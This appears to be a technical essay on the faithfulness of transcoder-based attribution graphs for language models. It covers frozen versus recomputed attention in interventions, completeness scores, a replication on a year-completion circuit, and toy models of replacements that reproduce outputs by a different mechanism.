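| **JumpReLU** | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| **Cross-Layer BatchTopK** | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| **Per-Layer TopK** | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |

With the best method, about 62% of the influence on the answer traces back to the prompt through features alone, and the other 38% starts at error nodes. About 90% of the input to a typical important node is explained, but the figure for whole paths is lower because a path has to avoid error nodes at every step.

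These scores are useful for measuring how far a reader can trace a graph before getting stuck, but they are weaker measures of general quality. JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but came second on replacement, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features. The scores also don't track how well transcoders reproduce the model's output when they run without error correction. Lindsey and colleagues describe an experiment on GPT-2 in which extra training lowered the KL divergence between the replacement model's predictions and the original's from 0.33 to 0.20, while the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

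Zhuo and colleagues dropped every prompt in which the answer had already appeared, to exclude answers that are trivial to predict. This is sensible for testing transcoders, but it removes the Aunt Sally prompt and every other case of plain induction. It would probably also remove many multiple-choice questions, since the letter of the right answer appears next to the option. Their average therefore leaves out many of the prompts on which a frozen graph is most likely to miss the deciding step, although including them wouldn't necessarily have lowered the average.

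Published averages usually describe whole graphs, but people read pruned ones. On one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' default pruning left 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.70, while a lighter pruning left 236 nodes and gave 0.87. The calculation counts pruned nodes as errors, so the score reflects what pruning removed, except for features that act only on attention.

### Do the graphs predict the effects of changes?

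Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model mechanistically faithful to the extent that it responds to changes as the original does. They tested this in several ways on their 18-layer model.

One test removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. A feature's influence score predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both did better than the feature's activation alone. Another test on 20 prompts measured how each removal changed the features downstream. The sizes of these changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph.

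That correlation is good, but the setup almost guarantees part of it. With attention fixed, the edge from feature A to feature B is A's activation multiplied by a constant, so removing A from the real model subtracts nearly that amount from B's input. Ameisen and colleagues point this out. A more informative test is whether B's change then alters a third feature, C, as predicted, because that depends on whether the model's real MLP layers respond as the transcoder features do.

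In a broader test, the researchers made the same change to the local replacement model and the original model at one token position, then compared the resulting changes in later layers. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The agreement got much worse with each further layer. The directions of the changes diverged gradually, but their sizes could differ greatly, possibly because the local model keeps its normalisation denominators constant. Larger transcoders reconstruct the MLP outputs better, but were if anything slightly less faithful.

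Many of the researchers' steering experiments succeeded even though agreement fades this quickly, because those experiments were easier to pass. The researchers usually changed a whole group of similar features, checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction, and used whichever range of layers gave the largest effect. The changes were often large as well. Setting a feature to zero frequently did too little to change the answer, so the researchers had to push it to a negative multiple of its original value.

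In all of these experiments, Ameisen and colleagues fixed the original model's attention patterns at their values from the undisturbed run. The disagreement they measured therefore comes from the MLP layers and the normalisation. Letting the patterns respond would add another source of disagreement, whose size these experiments did not measure.

### Frozen and free attention during an intervention

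When a researcher removes a feature, the heads in later layers can either keep their recorded patterns or compute new ones. The difference is easy to work out for the head in the example above. Suppose one more feature, at the second position, supplies all of that position's single point of attention score. Removing each feature in turn changes the answer's logit as follows:

| Feature removed | Edge in the graph | Change with attention frozen | Change with attention free |
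|---|---|---|---|
| **Content feature** | 8.8 | −8.8 | −8.8 |
| **Matching feature** | 0 | 0 | −3.8 |
| **Rival feature at the second position** | 0 | 0 | +0.7 |

With attention frozen, the experiment necessarily agrees with the graph in every row, because both assume that the attention pattern is constant. Only the last column shows that two of the features mattered and that one of them worked against the answer.

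A feature can also both supply content and raise the attention score. Suppose one feature supplies 10 points of content and 2 of the 3 points of attention score, and a second feature at the same position supplies another 4 points of content. Removing the first feature loses 8.8 points if attention is frozen, but 10.3 if attention can change, because the head then also copies less of the second feature.

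Letting attention patterns change can also make an effect smaller. On the Aunt Sally prompt, other heads partly compensated for the steered ones, and freezing the other heads' patterns reduced this compensation. Frozen and free experiments therefore measure different things. Freezing the patterns isolates what a feature sends through the heads, which is the right comparison for checking an edge. To support a claim about what caused an answer, the patterns should be left free, because that shows what the model would actually do.

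Running an intervention both with attention patterns frozen and with them recomputed takes one more forward pass than running either alone, and the difference between the results estimates how much of the effect passes through changes in attention. A large difference is a clear sign that a graph built with frozen attention has left out something important. A small difference is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because other heads may have compensated and hidden the effect.

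According to Hanna and colleagues, the circuit-tracer library offers three kinds of intervention. The default is iterative patching, which recomputes the transcoder features after a change so that one feature can activate others. Constrained patching holds the MLP outputs fixed within a chosen range of layers, and the third option is direct-effects patching. These settings mainly concern the MLP layers, and in describing them Hanna and colleagues don't specify whether the attention patterns stay frozen. Anyone reporting results from the library should therefore check whether they were frozen and state it.

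At least one of Hanna and colleagues' experiments must have let some attention respond to the intervention. Given "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" (Fact: Michael Jordan plays), Gemma 2 (2B) normally continues with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they suppressed the features for Spanish while the model wrote several words, it produced "basket for the Boston Celtics". Words the model has not yet written have no recorded attention pattern, so it had to compute their attention afresh. The result supports the role that the Spanish features have in the graph, but it doesn't show whether they acted because heads copied them or because they changed where heads attended.

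### A replication where the MLP layers do the work

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests circuit tracing on a circuit that other researchers had already worked out. The task is to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found MLP neurons that promote years later than the one in the prompt and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire chose the task because it relies heavily on MLP layers, which cross-layer transcoders are meant to explain.

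The researchers trained a transcoder with about 590,000 features and built a graph for the 1711 prompt. They then took the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers and measured which years each feature promoted as the year in the prompt varied.

The features only partly matched the known circuit. Several influential features did promote larger numbers, but one of the strongest favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the year in the prompt. Others looked like entries in a lookup table. One responded only to prompt years from 06 to 14, and another only to 11. The researchers also found features that the earlier account had not led them to expect. One of these promoted even numbers after an odd year, and was also active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". Another fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task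 required.

Some of this untidiness may come from selecting features on a single prompt, whereas the earlier study combined many. Goodfire suggests that using more prompts might remove some distracting features. But the graph and the older analysis describe the computation rather differently, even on a task chosen to suit the method.

The replication doesn't test how well the method handles attention. The graph has many strong connections from the "11" to the last token, as expected, but because the attention patterns are frozen, it can't show why heads attended to the "11". The detailed analysis covered only features at the last token, after the heads had moved the year there. Goodfire notes that this analysis didn't use the method's ability to trace interactions between positions, and suggests studying how the noun affects the answer, since some kinds of event last longer than others. That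 would be a harder test, because the noun could affect the answer by being copied, by changing where heads attend, or both.

### The right output by another route

Training a replacement for attention in order to add it to a graph brings a different danger, that the replacement can produce the right output by a method the model doesn't use. Replacements for MLP layers already have this problem. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2025, shows it by training transcoders on repeated data to replace a network that computes absolute values.

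Repetition in the training data could lead a transcoder to compute a layer's output differently from the layer itself. For example, if a layer turns (3, −2, 5) into (3, 2, 5), a transcoder that works the same way needs three active features, one for each number. But if this exact input is common in the training data, the transcoder can instead learn a single feature that detects the whole input and writes the whole output. The sparsity penalty favours this solution because it reconstructs the output perfectly with two fewer active features.

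The difference appears only when the input changes. If the −2 becomes −1, the real layer gives (3, 1, 5). The memorising feature still activates, about 5% less strongly, and outputs roughly (2.8, 1.9, 4.7). It shrinks all three numbers slightly, although only the second should have changed.

The article also explains that the damage should be limited because each transcoder has to match the model's real state after a single nonlinear step, which leaves little room to compute that state by a different method. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same program. The toy model shows that this constraint doesn't fully prevent the damage.

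Cross-layer transcoders can diverge more from the model's computation because their features can write directly to much later layers. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, used a toy model of true-or-false logic whose real circuit they knew. The transcoders replaced multi-step computations with sums of single steps. Their outputs were correct, but the explanation left out the intermediate steps.

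Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case in their 18-layer model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders contains a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, along with Denmark features that reinforce them. The cross-layer graph replaces this path with features in the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but if the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other in the model, it doesn't show this.

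The same reasoning should apply to trained replacements for attention, though this is an inference from the MLP results. The risk may be even greater for attention layers, because Lorsa is trained to match a layer's output but not the attention pattern inside it.

Suppose the model's attention heads find "Sally" by looking for the name of an aunt. If most of the training text mentions only one person at a time, a replacement head that attends to the most recent name would usually give the same output. But if a prompt mentions Aunt Sally and then a neighbour called Tom, the replacement head would attend to "Tom" while the model's heads would still attend to "Sally".

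### Comparing graphs with and without attention

The case studies by Kamath and colleagues are good evidence that leaving out attention matters on the Aunt Sally and multiple-choice prompts. But they tested particular explanations and did not measure how well each kind of graph predicts the effects of interventions in general.

The replacement score would be a poor basis for a wider comparison because it would tend to favour the frozen graph. A frozen graph uses the model's exact attention patterns, so it has no attention errors. A graph that rebuilds the attention output from trained parts needs error nodes for whatever those parts miss, so its score could easily be lower even though it explains more.

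For a fairer test, researchers would build both kinds of graph for the same randomly chosen prompts, including ones where the answer appears earlier in the text. They would then remove features from the original model, let its attention patterns change in response, and check which graph better predicted the effects. The tools are now public, since Neuronpedia can generate graphs with Lorsa heads and QK tracing for one open model.

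The usual graphs leave out inactive features as well as attention patterns, so they can't explain an answer that depended on a feature being switched off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, features for well-known people suppress features for being unable to answer. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Comparing such prompts could also be a quick check on attention. If a head attends to different words in the two prompts and the answer changes too, the graph of either prompt, which holds attention fixed, is probably missing part of the cause.

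### Where a frozen graph is enough

Graphs with frozen attention are still useful on prompts where the MLP layers determine the answer, such as addition. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6 in "36+59=", Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit changed to that of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, though the same logic would predict 92, so the explanation isn't perfect. But the experiment confirms that the model handles the last digit and the rough size of the sum separately, regardless of why the heads attended to the two numbers.

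In *Whose Effect Is It?*, an average of 90% of a patching effect remained when attention weights were frozen, which also suggests that frozen graphs are a reasonable starting point. But on some prompts, nearly all of the effect could depend on changes in attention weights, so the average doesn't show that any particular graph is faithful.

A graph computed with frozen attention patterns supports only a conditional claim: given that the heads attended to these words, this is how the model used what they copied. Anyone who publishes such a graph should state this condition next to it, because readers can't see it in the graph or its scores. The condition matters most where an edge is missing or weak, as with "National" in the acronym prompt. Testing why requires an experiment in which the attention patterns can change.
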